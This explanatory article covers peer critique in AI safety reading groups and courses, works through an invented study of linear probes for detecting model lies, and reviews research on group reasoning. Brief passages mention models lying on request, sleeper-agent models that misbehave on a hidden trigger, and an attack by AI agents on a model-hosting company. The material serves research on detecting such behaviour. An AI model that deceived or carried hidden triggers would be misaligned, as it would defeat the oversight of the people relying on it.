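# Peer critique in AI safety reading groups, local groups and discussion courses

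## AI safety reading groups, local groups and discussion courses

AI safety researchers study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, find out what the systems can do, and limit the harm when they misbehave. A doctoral student in the field has a supervisor, and a laboratory employee has colleagues who need to read their work, but someone who learns from public papers in their spare time has nobody whose job is to point out mistakes.

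Many such people join a group, such as a weekly video call, a university club or a free online course. The person who disagrees with them there is usually a peer, another member who knows about as much about the subject as they do. Knowledge varies by topic as well as by person, so two members can be peers one week and not the next. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course for people with a technical background, covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), mechanistic interpretability (working out what the computations inside a neural network do), evaluations and red-teaming (testing models, sometimes by attacking them), AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people cannot easily check). A security engineer taking the course may be strong in red-teaming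 but a beginner in interpretability.

### What a member does in a week

In a paper reading group, members are expected to read a paper before joining a call where one person presents it and the rest ask questions. One such group meets online most Tuesdays to discuss evaluations. BlueDot Impact sponsors it, but it runs independently, and anyone who attends can suggest a paper or volunteer to present one. Its schedule lists 61 past sessions between April 2025 and early August 2026. At 15 of them the presenter had written or co-written the work under discussion, and at nearly all the others a host or member explained other people's work. This difference matters to anyone hoping to be corrected, because an author knows what the experiment did, while a member presenting someone else's paper relies on what it reports and may have misread it.

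The material is also very new. For 11 August 2026 the group scheduled a paper dated 16 July. A week earlier its members had discussed blog posts and a podcast episode about an attack that OpenAI's agents had made the month before on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A paper less than four weeks old may not yet have the settled answers that a confused reader can usually look up for a textbook, so the members have to work out for themselves whether its claims hold. Other reading groups keep a slower pace. The AISafety.com Reading Group, for example, meets every fortnight, according to *Communities* (2026), a directory of AI safety groups on the same website.

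University groups usually start newcomers on a course of set readings, which student organisers often call a fellowship. In the version that many groups ran in 2022, members spent about two and a half hours on readings and exercises, then an hour and a half in a discussion with three to five other students and a facilitator, who ran the session. They repeated this for a semester. Members who have finished the course can move on to paper discussions, talks, coding or research projects. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found new groups, reports that the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley instead grew out of paper-reading groups.

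Members of these groups differ a lot in background. At Imperial College London in 2022, a weekly paper group drew 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing. At Georgia Tech that spring, 33 people took the introductory course, and about 30 of them had never been involved with the effective altruism group that organised it (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many early AI safety groups began inside it). A peer at Imperial could probably tell whether somebody had misdescribed a training method, but a first-year student who signed up for an introductory course because it came with a free book may not be able to.

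City groups meet less often and mix students with people who have jobs. The Tokyo group holds a monthly *benkyōkai*, or study group, to keep up with the literature. The Toronto group offers informal presentations, discussion and debate, and practical coding. The Buenos Aires hub works mainly with students and runs discussion groups, reading clubs and courses, so its weekly activities are much like a university group's. *Communities* lists a London group that brings together safety researchers, cybersecurity specialists, engineers who deploy AI and policymakers. Who counts as a peer in such a group depends on the subject, since the person who knows least about neural networks may know most about how a regulator works.

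Facilitated courses require the most from their members and have the most regular format. BlueDot Impact's technical course takes 30 hours, spread over six weeks at five hours a week or six days at five hours a day. According to BlueDot, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing for each unit, then join about eight peers in a two-hour Zoom discussion led by a facilitator. BlueDot describes the facilitators as AI safety experts. Applicants should already understand the basics of language model training, and BlueDot offers a two-hour introduction for those who do not. It groups participants partly by availability. Most of its other courses, on topics such as AI strategy and governance, also use two-hour discussions and run for five days or five weeks.

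The length of the calls and the gap between them affect how much criticism a participant can get. If eight participants and a facilitator spoke for equal time, each would have about 13 minutes. A group cannot go through everyone's written answers in that time, so most of what a participant wrote beforehand will get no comment unless they bring it up. After someone disagrees with them, part-time participants have a week to go back to the reading before the next call, while intensive participants have one night.

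### How the course format arose

The course began as an attempt to fix problems with a reading group. In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. According to the people who later organised the course, it was unclear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, and regular members had large, haphazard gaps in their knowledge. Keen newcomers could not follow the discussion and left. The discussion also did little to improve knowledgeable members' understanding, and the quality of each meeting depended on who turned up.

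In November 2020 the organisers discussed this with Richard Ngo, a researcher who later worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Ngo offered to write a curriculum that took people through the field in a sensible order. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world signed up to try it. They met for seven weeks between January and March 2021 in two cohorts of five, one facilitated by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. The organisers wanted to test the readings and prepare the ten to lead cohorts themselves. These first participants had a researcher as facilitator every week, which most later participants in local versions could not count on.

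Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially, and the Cambridge organisers opened it to the public. They had expected about 50 applications for the summer of 2021 and got around 260. They accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators. To avoid the old group's trouble, they ranked everyone by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career level, and grouped people of similar rank.

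That decision did much to make the course a place for criticism among peers in the strict sense. In a matched cohort nobody is lost or bored, and people can say "I don't follow this step" without much embarrassment. The drawback is that anyone who could have corrected the group's mistakes is in a different cohort, so only the facilitator is in a position to notice what the group as a whole doesn't know.

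BlueDot Impact, which dates from 2022, has carried the format on, and its alumni network still goes by a version of the original course's name, AI Safety Fundamentals. The session itself has changed only modestly:

| Version | Live discussion | Group | Preparation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge course, summer 2021 | 1.5 hours | about 5 and a facilitator | about 2 hours of reading | 7 weeks, then an optional 4-week project |
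| Student groups, 2022 | 1.5 hours | 4 to 6 and a facilitator | 2.5 hours of reading and exercises | one semester |
| BlueDot Impact, technical course, 2026 | 2 hours | about 8 and a facilitator | 2 to 3 hours of reading and writing | 6 weeks or 6 days |

Some of the few published comments on what the discussions were like also date from the summer of 2021. About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the sessions, and 83 filled in the survey afterwards. Respondents valued the weekly meeting as a reason to do the reading at all. Some said it helped them begin to clear up confusions, or find exactly where they disagreed with someone from a similar background. One suggestion was that facilitators press people to state a definite view and give their reasons. The written exercises mostly failed. Facilitators did not ask about them, so many participants skipped them.

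This testimony is useful for learning whether people liked the format and why, but it comes from about half of the participants. It cannot show that the discussions made anyone's beliefs more accurate, because a participant who left with the same wrong idea as the rest of the cohort would have had no reason to mention it.

### Size and funding

In 2022 one organiser knew of 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, and about 30 by November of that year. The number has since grown several times over, mostly with the support of Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives money and advice to students who lead AI safety groups. In autumn 2025, the latest round with a count by university, it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

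There are larger figures, but they measure different things. Kairos wrote in 2026 that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers per semester to over 100, but several organisers may run the same club. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job description from September 2026, puts the worldwide network at nearly 100 groups. Some of those have experienced leaders who take a grant without joining the fellowship, which probably explains part of the difference between 51 and 100. Coverage is patchy even in the United States, where the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities.

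The courses have grown as well. BlueDot Impact reports having trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, up from over 5,000 in an older summary of its work. Either total may include people who took its biosecurity course. All these numbers come from organisations that use them to help recruit and raise money. They are reliable enough to show that thousands of people have encountered AI safety this way, but they count enrolments, organisers and clubs, and clubs can differ greatly in size.

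Until 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, paid for many student groups directly through its University Organizer Fellowship. In July of that year, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Kairos would take over this funding and merge it with its own mentoring scheme. Open Philanthropy closed its programme the same day. It explained that it generally preferred to move small grants elsewhere and that organisers did better with more active support than it could give, but stressed that it still thought highly of the groups. Kairos already had some Open Philanthropy money for this work, from a grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship.

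Kairos promised to fund groups at levels similar to before. Organisers of clubs that are not legal entities now pay with a spending-capped card from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that holds the funds on their behalf. The money can go on computing time, visiting speakers or pizza. Fellows also get a mentor, normally someone who has run a student group for at least a year, who advises on planning and outreach. A mentor can do this well without being able to tell whether a member's research plan is sound.

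Organisers do not need to be experts to receive funding. Topaz asks that applicants have a strong interest in AI safety and know enough to explain its core concerns to a beginner. This seems reasonable for a programme that wants new clubs at universities with no safety researchers, but it means that the student leading the discussion may be a peer like the other members.

The sums have since become much larger. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). That covers all of Kairos's work, including a research mentorship programme and a series of workshops. Kairos's figure for university groups is $9.5 million over the next two years. Spread evenly over 100 groups, that would be about $47,500 per group per year, far more than the cost of a reading list and a room. However, Kairos also wants to found new groups and is considering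 paid regional organisers.

Kairos provides most of the support these groups now get, and many of them have taught from the same Cambridge curriculum. Organisers in Chile and Wisconsin can use the same collection of articles on running a group. This saves a lot of duplicated effort, but it also makes members who have never met more likely to have read the same introductions and, where those are unclear, to have misunderstood them in the same way.

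### What members criticise in each other

Some of the criticism in these groups is about whether a member has understood a text. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper by the evaluation organisation METR that the Tuesday evaluations group discussed in February and March 2026, uses a term that is easy to misread. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. A reader could take a two-hour horizon to mean that the model can work for two hours without going wrong. Another member can normally settle the matter by reading out the paper's definition.

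A second member might accept the definition and argue that, since the horizon keeps doubling, AI systems will soon be able to do a month of research unaided. Members can't settle whether that follows just by rereading the paper. To object, they have to ask whether the test tasks resemble research, or whether succeeding half the time is good enough for the purpose, and answering takes judgement and facts from outside the reading. The evaluations group had some help, because its February session paired METR's paper with *Against the METR graph*, and Nathan Witkin, who wrote that critique, presented. The following week a member led a further discussion of the original paper. In most discussions of an argument, members have no published critique to hand and must come up with the objections themselves.

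Members also criticise each other's projects and drafts, such as experiment plans, code, policy memos and blog posts. Often the fault is that something is missing. Suppose a member wants to estimate time horizons for a new set of tasks and has timed two friends to get the human baseline. The plan may be clear and correct as far as it goes, and a careful peer who has never run such a study might still not ask how reliable two people's times are. The optional project in the 2021 course gave participants about ten hours over four weeks, and many said afterwards that they had needed more time, or more support from their cohort, facilitator or experts. BlueDot now offers project work as a separate 30-hour course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, with weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert.

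## What peer critique is and which errors it can find

Peer critique is a member's specific, reasoned claim that something in another member's answer, argument, plan or draft is wrong or unsupported. "Two friends' times can't serve as a human baseline, because one slow friend could double the average" is a critique of the time-horizon plan. The author and anyone else on the call can check this claim, and it may turn out to be mistaken. Encouragement such as "Great start, keep going" matters because it may keep an unpaid volunteer working on the project, but it gives them nothing to check.

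General discussion is harder to distinguish from critique, because most critique happens during discussion. A group can talk for an hour about whether AI systems will deceive their developers without anyone saying that a particular statement by someone else is false. A member may privately notice their own mistake during that hour, but a lively session is not evidence that members corrected each other.

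Liu and Carless, in *Peer feedback*, use "peer assessment" for students grading each other and "peer feedback" for detailed comments without a grade. Critique is narrower than feedback, which also includes praise, questions and suggestions about style. Reading groups don't give marks, so they avoid some common problems, such as students overmarking their friends or giving the highest marks to whoever talks most. Liu and Carless also describe students who resist because they doubt that their classmates know enough to comment, and this problem remains even without grades. Liu and Carless add that students are sometimes more perceptive than their classmates think. Whether the doubt is fair depends a lot on the kind of mistake the classmates are trying to find.

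### What a reader needs in order to see an error

A reader who knows little about the subject can still find some errors by checking carefully, such as a wrong sum, a mislabelled axis, or a figure in the abstract that differs from the one in the table. The author is often worse at finding these than a stranger, because they read what they meant to write.

An error of logic is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence offered for it. The evidence and the conclusion are both on the page, so a reader can look for the error by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is true.

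Errors of method are harder to find because the problem is usually something missing, as in the time-horizon plan. The reader has to know what should be there, either from general training (a psychologist will ask what the comparison group was) or from experience with the particular technique.

Members can't detect ignorance of earlier work through careful reasoning alone. If someone published a refutation last month, at least one member must have read it or know what to search for.

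Finally, a project can be correct in every detail and still address a question that doesn't matter. To notice this, a reader needs some idea of what people in the field would do differently if they had the answer. Experienced researchers also disagree about which questions matter, so a beginner who receives this criticism has a hard time telling whether to act on it.

### A draft with five mistakes

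In an invented example, a learner partway through a technical course wants to detect when a language model is lying. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from those numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the score into a prediction ŷ, in this case "honest" or "deceptive".

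The learner tells a model to answer 100 factual questions truthfully and another 100 with a lie. To get more data, they have the model rephrase each answer four times, which brings the total to 1,000 sentences. They shuffle these, train the probe on 800 and test it on the other 200. It labels 172 correctly. In the draft they report "172 of 200 held-out sentences (91%)" and conclude that linear probes can detect when an AI system is deceiving its users.

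*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim, reporting that linear probes could tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy in the best cases but did no better than chance in the smallest models.

The wrong percentage is easy to find. The draft reports 172 out of 200 as 91%, and any peer who does the division will get 86%. If the draft had given only the percentage, nobody could have caught the error from the text.

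A peer can also find the gap between the test set and real deception. The test sentences are lies that the model told because someone asked it to, but the conclusion is about a model misleading people unasked. A peer can see this gap without knowing anything about probes, but probably can't say how much it matters in practice. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two existing deception probes on honest text that resembled deception: sarcasm, games in which the model gives only wrong answers, characters such as a medieval peasant, and an actor or translator repeating somebody else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. A peer who has never heard of that experiment could still usefully ask what the probe would do with a joke.

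The draft doesn't check whether the probe relies on surface word cues. If the model uses "definitely" more often when told to lie, the probe could score well by picking up traces of that word without tracking deception. The learner could test this by training a second classifier on the words alone. If it scored 84%, the activations would have added only two percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, requires a similar baseline, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets.

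It also requires a control with randomised labels, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns labels at random and trains the probe again. Any success must now come from the probe's own capacity to learn arbitrary patterns, so the researcher subtracts this score from the real one to get the probe's selectivity. However, this control wouldn't expose the "definitely" problem, because randomising the labels also breaks the link between the word and the label. A peer who had just read about control tasks might ask for the random-label version, see a good result and conclude that nothing is wrong. But a member with training in experiments may well ask whether something simpler explains the score, even if they have never trained a probe.

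The learner missed *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), in which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception. They used examples in which something that usually goes with truth went with falsehood instead. In one set, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", followed the instruction and the right answer, "(13)", did not, so a probe that had learned to detect obedience would get it backwards. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. von Klinski and colleagues also point out that several of the probes were trained on data in which the prompt alone gave away the label, for instance by telling the model to be honest or to deceive. The learner's data has the same fault. They also offer a new probe that passed all three tests, which the learner could have started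 from. A peer who hasn't read the paper can't mention it unless somebody thinks to search for earlier work.

The remaining error is the leak. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes performance look better than it is. Here the learner rephrased the answers before splitting them into training and test sets, so more than 99% of the test sentences have another version in the training set. Each question got either a true answer or a lie, so the probe can do well by learning that sentences about the Moon landing, for example, are deceptive.

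Even an expert could not see this from the draft, because the author describes the test sentences as "held-out" and never mentions the rephrasing. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers on predicting civil wars in their preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), and concluded that readers could not have caught any of the leakage errors from the papers alone. An oncology paper in *Nature* was cited over 600 times before anyone found its leak, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

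But a peer could find the leak by opening the data file, or by asking "Did you rephrase the answers before or after you split them?" Finding it depends on access to the data or the researcher as much as on expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question information sheet in which researchers have to argue that their model doesn't suffer from leakage. A peer with this list could ask for details they wouldn't otherwise know were important.

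Even if the author fixed all five mistakes, an experienced reviewer might say that people who monitor AI systems need to catch lies that nobody asked for, so another detector for lies told on request won't change anyone's plans. A peer could make the same objection, but the author would have less reason to believe it.

### How much extra readers help

Suppose a course group has about eight members, so seven can read the author's draft. If *n* readers each independently find a given error with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With seven readers and an illustrative value of *p* = 0.3, this is about 92%.

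*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted the formula to 11 studies in which people looked for faults in user interfaces. The average *p* was 0.31, but it ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Because of this spread, and because interface faults differ from mistakes in a research draft, 0.3 is only a convenient figure for showing how the arithmetic works.

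The 92% figure holds only if peers could find every error. Suppose nobody in the group has read von Klinski and colleagues, and nobody asks how the learner prepared the data. Then no member can find two of the draft's five errors, or 40%. The group finds 92% of the remaining 60%, which is 55% of the total. Doubling the number of peers to fourteen raises this to about 60%, which is the limit however many peers join. One outsider added to the original seven peers, who finds half of the errors they can't, raises the total by 20 percentage points to at least 75%, or somewhat more if the outsider also notices something the peers overlooked.

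This can happen even if no error is completely invisible. If half the errors have a *p* of 0.55 and the other half a *p* of 0.05, the average is still 0.3, but seven readers will find only about 65% of them. A group that put its members' average success rate into the formula would therefore overestimate the share of errors it finds.

One of Nielsen and Landauer's cases suggests that expertise makes a difference of this kind. Three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system. On average, each of the 31 non-specialists found 22% of the known problems, each of the 19 usability specialists found 41%, and each of the 14 people who also specialised in that type of interface found 60%. The curve fitted to the non-specialists' results levelled off at about 12 problems and both specialist curves at 16, as one would expect if nearly all the non-specialists were unable to find a few of the problems.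 However, Nielsen and Landauer caution that their model tends to underestimate totals.

The assumption that reviewers find errors independently also tends to overstate how many errors a reading group will find. Usability evaluators often inspect an interface separately, while group members on a call hear each other's comments and may have learned the subject from the same introductions. If all seven members of a group would miss the same error, having seven reviewers instead of one doesn't help find it.

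### False corrections

Peers can also "correct" something that was right. Suppose the learner writes that a probe on an early layer did no better than chance, and adds that this doesn't prove the information is absent there. Another member objects that if the probe can't find it, it isn't there. The objection is mistaken, and Barez and colleagues list this inference among the misuses of probing, because the activations may hold the information in a form that a simple probe can't extract. If the learner gives in, the draft gets worse and the learner comes to share the other member's false belief.

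A peer can also make the subtler mistake of applying a true principle where it isn't relevant. High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe found, and a peer who has recently learned this might tell the author to abandon the project. But a probe can be a useful detector without explaining how the model works. Barez and colleagues make this point about an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they meet a hidden trigger. Simple linear probes separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, which is what a safety filter needs. Beginners seem especially likely to make this mistake, since people often learn a rule before its exceptions.

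False corrections accumulate as a group grows, just as real finds do. Suppose the draft also contains 20 sound claims, and each peer has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to any one of them. Seven peers would on average find 2.8 of the three visible mistakes and object to 6 sound claims, so about two thirds of what the author heard would be wrong. With fourteen peers, the averages would be 3.0 and 10.2, so the extra seven would find almost nothing new and add about four false corrections.

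A group therefore needs both few misses and few false alarms, and it is easy to reduce one by increasing the other. Members who object to everything will miss little, but the author can't tell which objections to take seriously and may reasonably start ignoring them all. If members speak only when they are certain, they will raise few false alarms but let many mistakes through.

How sure a critic should be before speaking depends on how much harm a mistaken comment could do. The author can recheck a percentage in a minute, so even a vague suspicion is worth mentioning. An unnecessary control experiment might take up a weekend, and a mistaken "somebody has already done this" could end the project. Giving a reason also makes a false alarm quicker to dismiss. The author can check "I get 86% when I divide 172 by 200" in seconds, while "your numbers look off" could send them back through the whole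 draft.

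## When discussion among peers corrects mistakes

A learner who hears ten objections to a draft has to work out which are right, and in a group of peers nobody has the authority to decide. The group may still be able to work this out through discussion. People who have to give reasons for an answer may notice gaps in their reasoning. They may also judge other people's arguments better than their own, because they want their own to be right. And a correct answer should be easier to defend than a wrong one, since facts and logic support it. If all this is true, discussion among peers should tend to move towards the truth, even if none of them could have been sure of it alone.

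Researchers have tested these claims mostly on students, using questions with a known answer.

### Learning from neighbours or copying them

Much of the classroom evidence comes from peer instruction, a teaching method that the physicist Eric Mazur popularised. The teacher shows a multiple-choice question, and students vote alone, usually with a handheld clicker. They then talk to their neighbours and vote again. More of them are usually right the second time, but this could happen without anyone learning anything. Tin Tin Su, who worked on an experiment to test whether students were learning, told Inside Higher Ed of her concern that they might just be adopting a neighbour's answer.

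*Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in a genetics course with about 350 students. On 16 occasions, the class voted on a question, discussed it and voted again. Then, before hearing the right answer, each student answered a new question alone. The new question tested the same concept with different facts, so having copied a neighbour's answer to the first question would not help.

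On average, 52% of students were right at first, 68% after discussion and 73% on the new question. Of the students who were wrong at first, 42% were right after discussion, and 77% of those also got the new question right. So most of the students whose answers improved seem to have learned something they could use again.

Smith and colleagues also concluded that discussion improved understanding in groups where nobody had been right at first. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, notes that some of these groups reached the correct answer together. On the hardest questions, only 16% of students were right alone, so many groups must have had nobody to copy from (about half, if students sat in random groups of four, since 0.84^4 ≈ 0.50). Yet 32% of students were right after discussion, and 54% were right on the new question. Across all the questions, 44% of the students who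 were wrong both before and after discussion got the new question right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But some of these students had probably sat with someone who was right and not believed them, so it is hard to tell how much groups gained when nobody had been right at first.

The jump from 32% to 54% is also a reason for caution, because it happened with no further discussion. Something students had heard may have made sense only later, or the second question may itself have helped by making them think about the concept again. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that successive questions on one topic might have their own benefit. They had no group that went without discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how much students would have gained from a few more minutes alone. In *Article*, a blog post about the experiment, Bruff (2009) proposed testing this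 by having some students discuss the first question while others spent longer thinking about it alone.

In *Peer Instruction*, Porter, Lee and colleagues repeated the sequence in two computing courses, with 51 and 45 students. They tossed a coin to decide which question in each pair came first, enforced silence during the individual votes, and hid the results. Students again did better on the new question than on their first vote, but nearly always worse than straight after discussion. This drop is consistent with some students having agreed with a neighbour without fully understanding why. In one course, 20% of all students started wrong, were right after discussion and then got the new question right. The share was 13% in the other computing course and 16% in the genetics course. So about one student in six gained an understanding they could apply elsewhere, but this includes anyone who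 would have worked it out alone.

### Whether the confident partner simply wins

Even if students aren't copying blindly, they may be deferring to whoever sounds surer. Confident people are right more often than unsure people, so this would raise a class's score without anyone having to judge an argument. In *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, Tullis and Goldstone (2020) tried to find out whether students defer to confidence or judge each other's arguments. They collected answers from 208 students to 86 questions in six of their own psychology and educational psychology classes. Most of the questions asked students to apply an idea to a new case. One asked which of four behaviours was a fixed action pattern and not a reflex (the answer was male bowerbirds building elaborate nests). Students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, talked to a neighbour, then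 answered and rated their confidence again.

After discussion, accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. Students corrected 28% of their wrong answers and gave up only 5% of their right ones. If partners who disagreed had always taken the more confident one's answer, accuracy would have been 69%, so confidence could explain about four of the seven percentage points gained. But students' final answers matched the more confident partner's in only 58% of disagreements. After adjusting for both partners' confidence, the odds that a student kept their answer were about 4.5 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones.

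Tullis and Goldstone think right answers have this advantage because they hold together better when someone tries to explain them. That is plausible, but they had to infer what happened in the conversations from votes and ratings. Students also missed many chances to improve. If each pair had settled on the right answer whenever either partner had it, accuracy would have reached 80%. Some of the students who were right may have had no good reason to offer, which would have left their partners with little reason to switch.

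Most corrections came from disagreement. Students who were wrong switched to the right answer 42% of the time when their partner had a different answer. But for 43% of wrong answers, the partner had chosen the same one. Partners who agreed changed their answers less than 3% of the time, though most of them were right and had no reason to change. The rate was probably higher for pairs who agreed on a wrong answer, and the other percentages imply that about one in ten of their answers became right. Students therefore gained much less from trying again after talking to somebody who agreed than from hearing a different answer, although questions that mislead both partners are probably harder.

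Neighbouring students gave the same answer more often than chance would predict. Tullis and Goldstone suspect this is because students sit near people who understand about as much as they do, and suggest pairing students at random to produce more disagreement. The organisers of the Cambridge AI safety course did roughly the opposite by matching cohorts, so fewer members may have had a different answer to offer.

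Neither Smith and colleagues nor Tullis and Goldstone had a comparison group of students who reconsidered their answers alone. But Tullis and Goldstone cite a 2019 experiment by Versteeg and colleagues, which suggests that students learn more from peer instruction than from explaining things to themselves.

### Judging someone else's argument

Researchers can test whether people recognise a good argument without having them talk to each other. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people a short puzzle online. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that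 it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Participants gave an answer and a reason, then read a short argument for a different answer. The researchers said another participant had written it. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and nearly all of them could then explain why. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. The argument came in writing from a stranger with no credentials, so readers had no tone of voice or reputation to go by.

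The researchers might have picked an unusually persuasive argument, so they repeated the test with arguments drawn at random from those that earlier participants had written. This time 41 of 83 people (49%) switched from wrong to right, and again nobody switched from right to wrong. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who got the altered version right was then persuaded by the argument.

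This is strong evidence that people can tell a sound argument from an unsound one when someone else makes it, at least when the argument fits in a sentence or two. There is less evidence that they judge other people's arguments *better* than their own. People who answered wrongly rated their own faulty reason at 75% of the maximum on average, but they hadn't yet seen a better one to compare it with. About half or more of the people who read a sound argument kept their wrong answer.

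Writing down reasons helped much less on this puzzle. In pilot versions, only about 5% of participants changed their minds while justifying their answer. Writing down reasons may help more with material that takes longer to explain. Tullis and Goldstone cite experiments in which students who had to explain how and why a problem was solved learned more than students who read the solution twice. But a member who prepares a talk to find their own mistakes may still miss some that a listener with a different answer would catch.

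### When one right member is enough

Groups can do far better than individuals on some reasoning problems. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a famous one in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? Many people choose A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

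Only 10 to 20% of people working alone solve Wason's problem. When Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70 to 80% solved it, according to Trouche and colleagues. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked people in several countries to predict how well groups would do on the problem. Every sample guessed too low, including one of psychologists who study reasoning. Moshman has since cautioned that groups can also be less rational than their members.

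Trouche and colleagues then tried the puzzle about Paul and Linda on groups of three to five Swiss students. In the 22 groups they analysed, 22% of students were right alone and 63% were right after discussion. Eleven groups included someone who had been right at the start, and all eleven adopted that answer. In five of them, one person convinced everybody else, though the others had all agreed on the same wrong answer. The most confident member was not always one of those who had been right. Three more groups found the right answer although none of their members had found it alone.

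The "eleven out of eleven" result leaves out a group that had a member with the right answer and still answered "cannot be determined", on the grounds that someone widowed or in a civil union might not fit either category. More importantly for learners, 24 of the 55 students who had agreed to the right answer in their groups could not then solve two new puzzles of the same kind alone.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", because one right member is enough to bring the group round. It depends on the problem having a demonstrable answer, one whose correctness a person can show by argument to someone who didn't hold it. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for this:

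- The members agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic.
- They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
- Members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

An argument can fail if just one of these is missing. In 1993 Levin and Druyan gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and discussion made their answers worse. Trouche and colleagues point out that the children had presumably never met the concept of angular speed, so they couldn't have recognised a correct explanation. A first-year student listening to an argument about gradients, the quantities a training algorithm uses to adjust a model, may be in the same position.

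Sometimes a member can show that their answer is right but can't explain what is wrong with the alternative. Trouche and colleagues asked French ten-year-olds about a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel his first profit. A child with the right answer prevailed in 14 of 15 groups on the two other arithmetic problems, but in only 8 of 13 on the stamp problem, where the most confident child often won even when wrong. The children who were right could add up the transactions, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they couldn't explain why it was a mistake to treat the first profit as cancelled. Someone who corrects a peer may therefore have to find out what makes the wrong answer attractive before giving the right one.

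A confident person can also persuade others of a wrong answer when the right one is easy to prove. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs solved simple mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of these pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues object that people in some earlier experiments could pick a right answer by chance. Someone who guessed can't show why the answer is right, so their failure to persuade others is weak evidence about how well good arguments work. The objection is fair, but people in real discussions are also sometimes right without a good reason.

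### When the majority decides

A more recent study found less support for the idea that one right member is enough. In 2025, Massolo and Traversi asked Argentine psychology students to judge whether syllogisms were valid (*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*). A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. When the syllogisms were about ordinary facts, individuals judged 71% correctly and groups 78%. When they were about abortion, individuals judged 67% correctly and groups 77%.

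Massolo and Traversi concluded that groups decided the factual task mostly by "truth-wins", where the group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it, and the abortion task mostly by following the majority. They suggested that members discussing abortion may have tried to convince each other of a political position instead of an answer about logic, though they called this highly speculative.

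The contrast between the two tasks is weaker than it first seems. When only one member had been right, the group got the answer right 27% of the time on the factual task and in 7 of 17 cases (41%) on the abortion task. If truth won on the first task and the majority on the second, the factual task should have had the higher rate. A group with four right members out of five also fits the truth-wins pattern, so a good overall fit doesn't show that lone dissenters persuaded anyone. Students could also only choose valid or invalid, so many who were right alone may have guessed.

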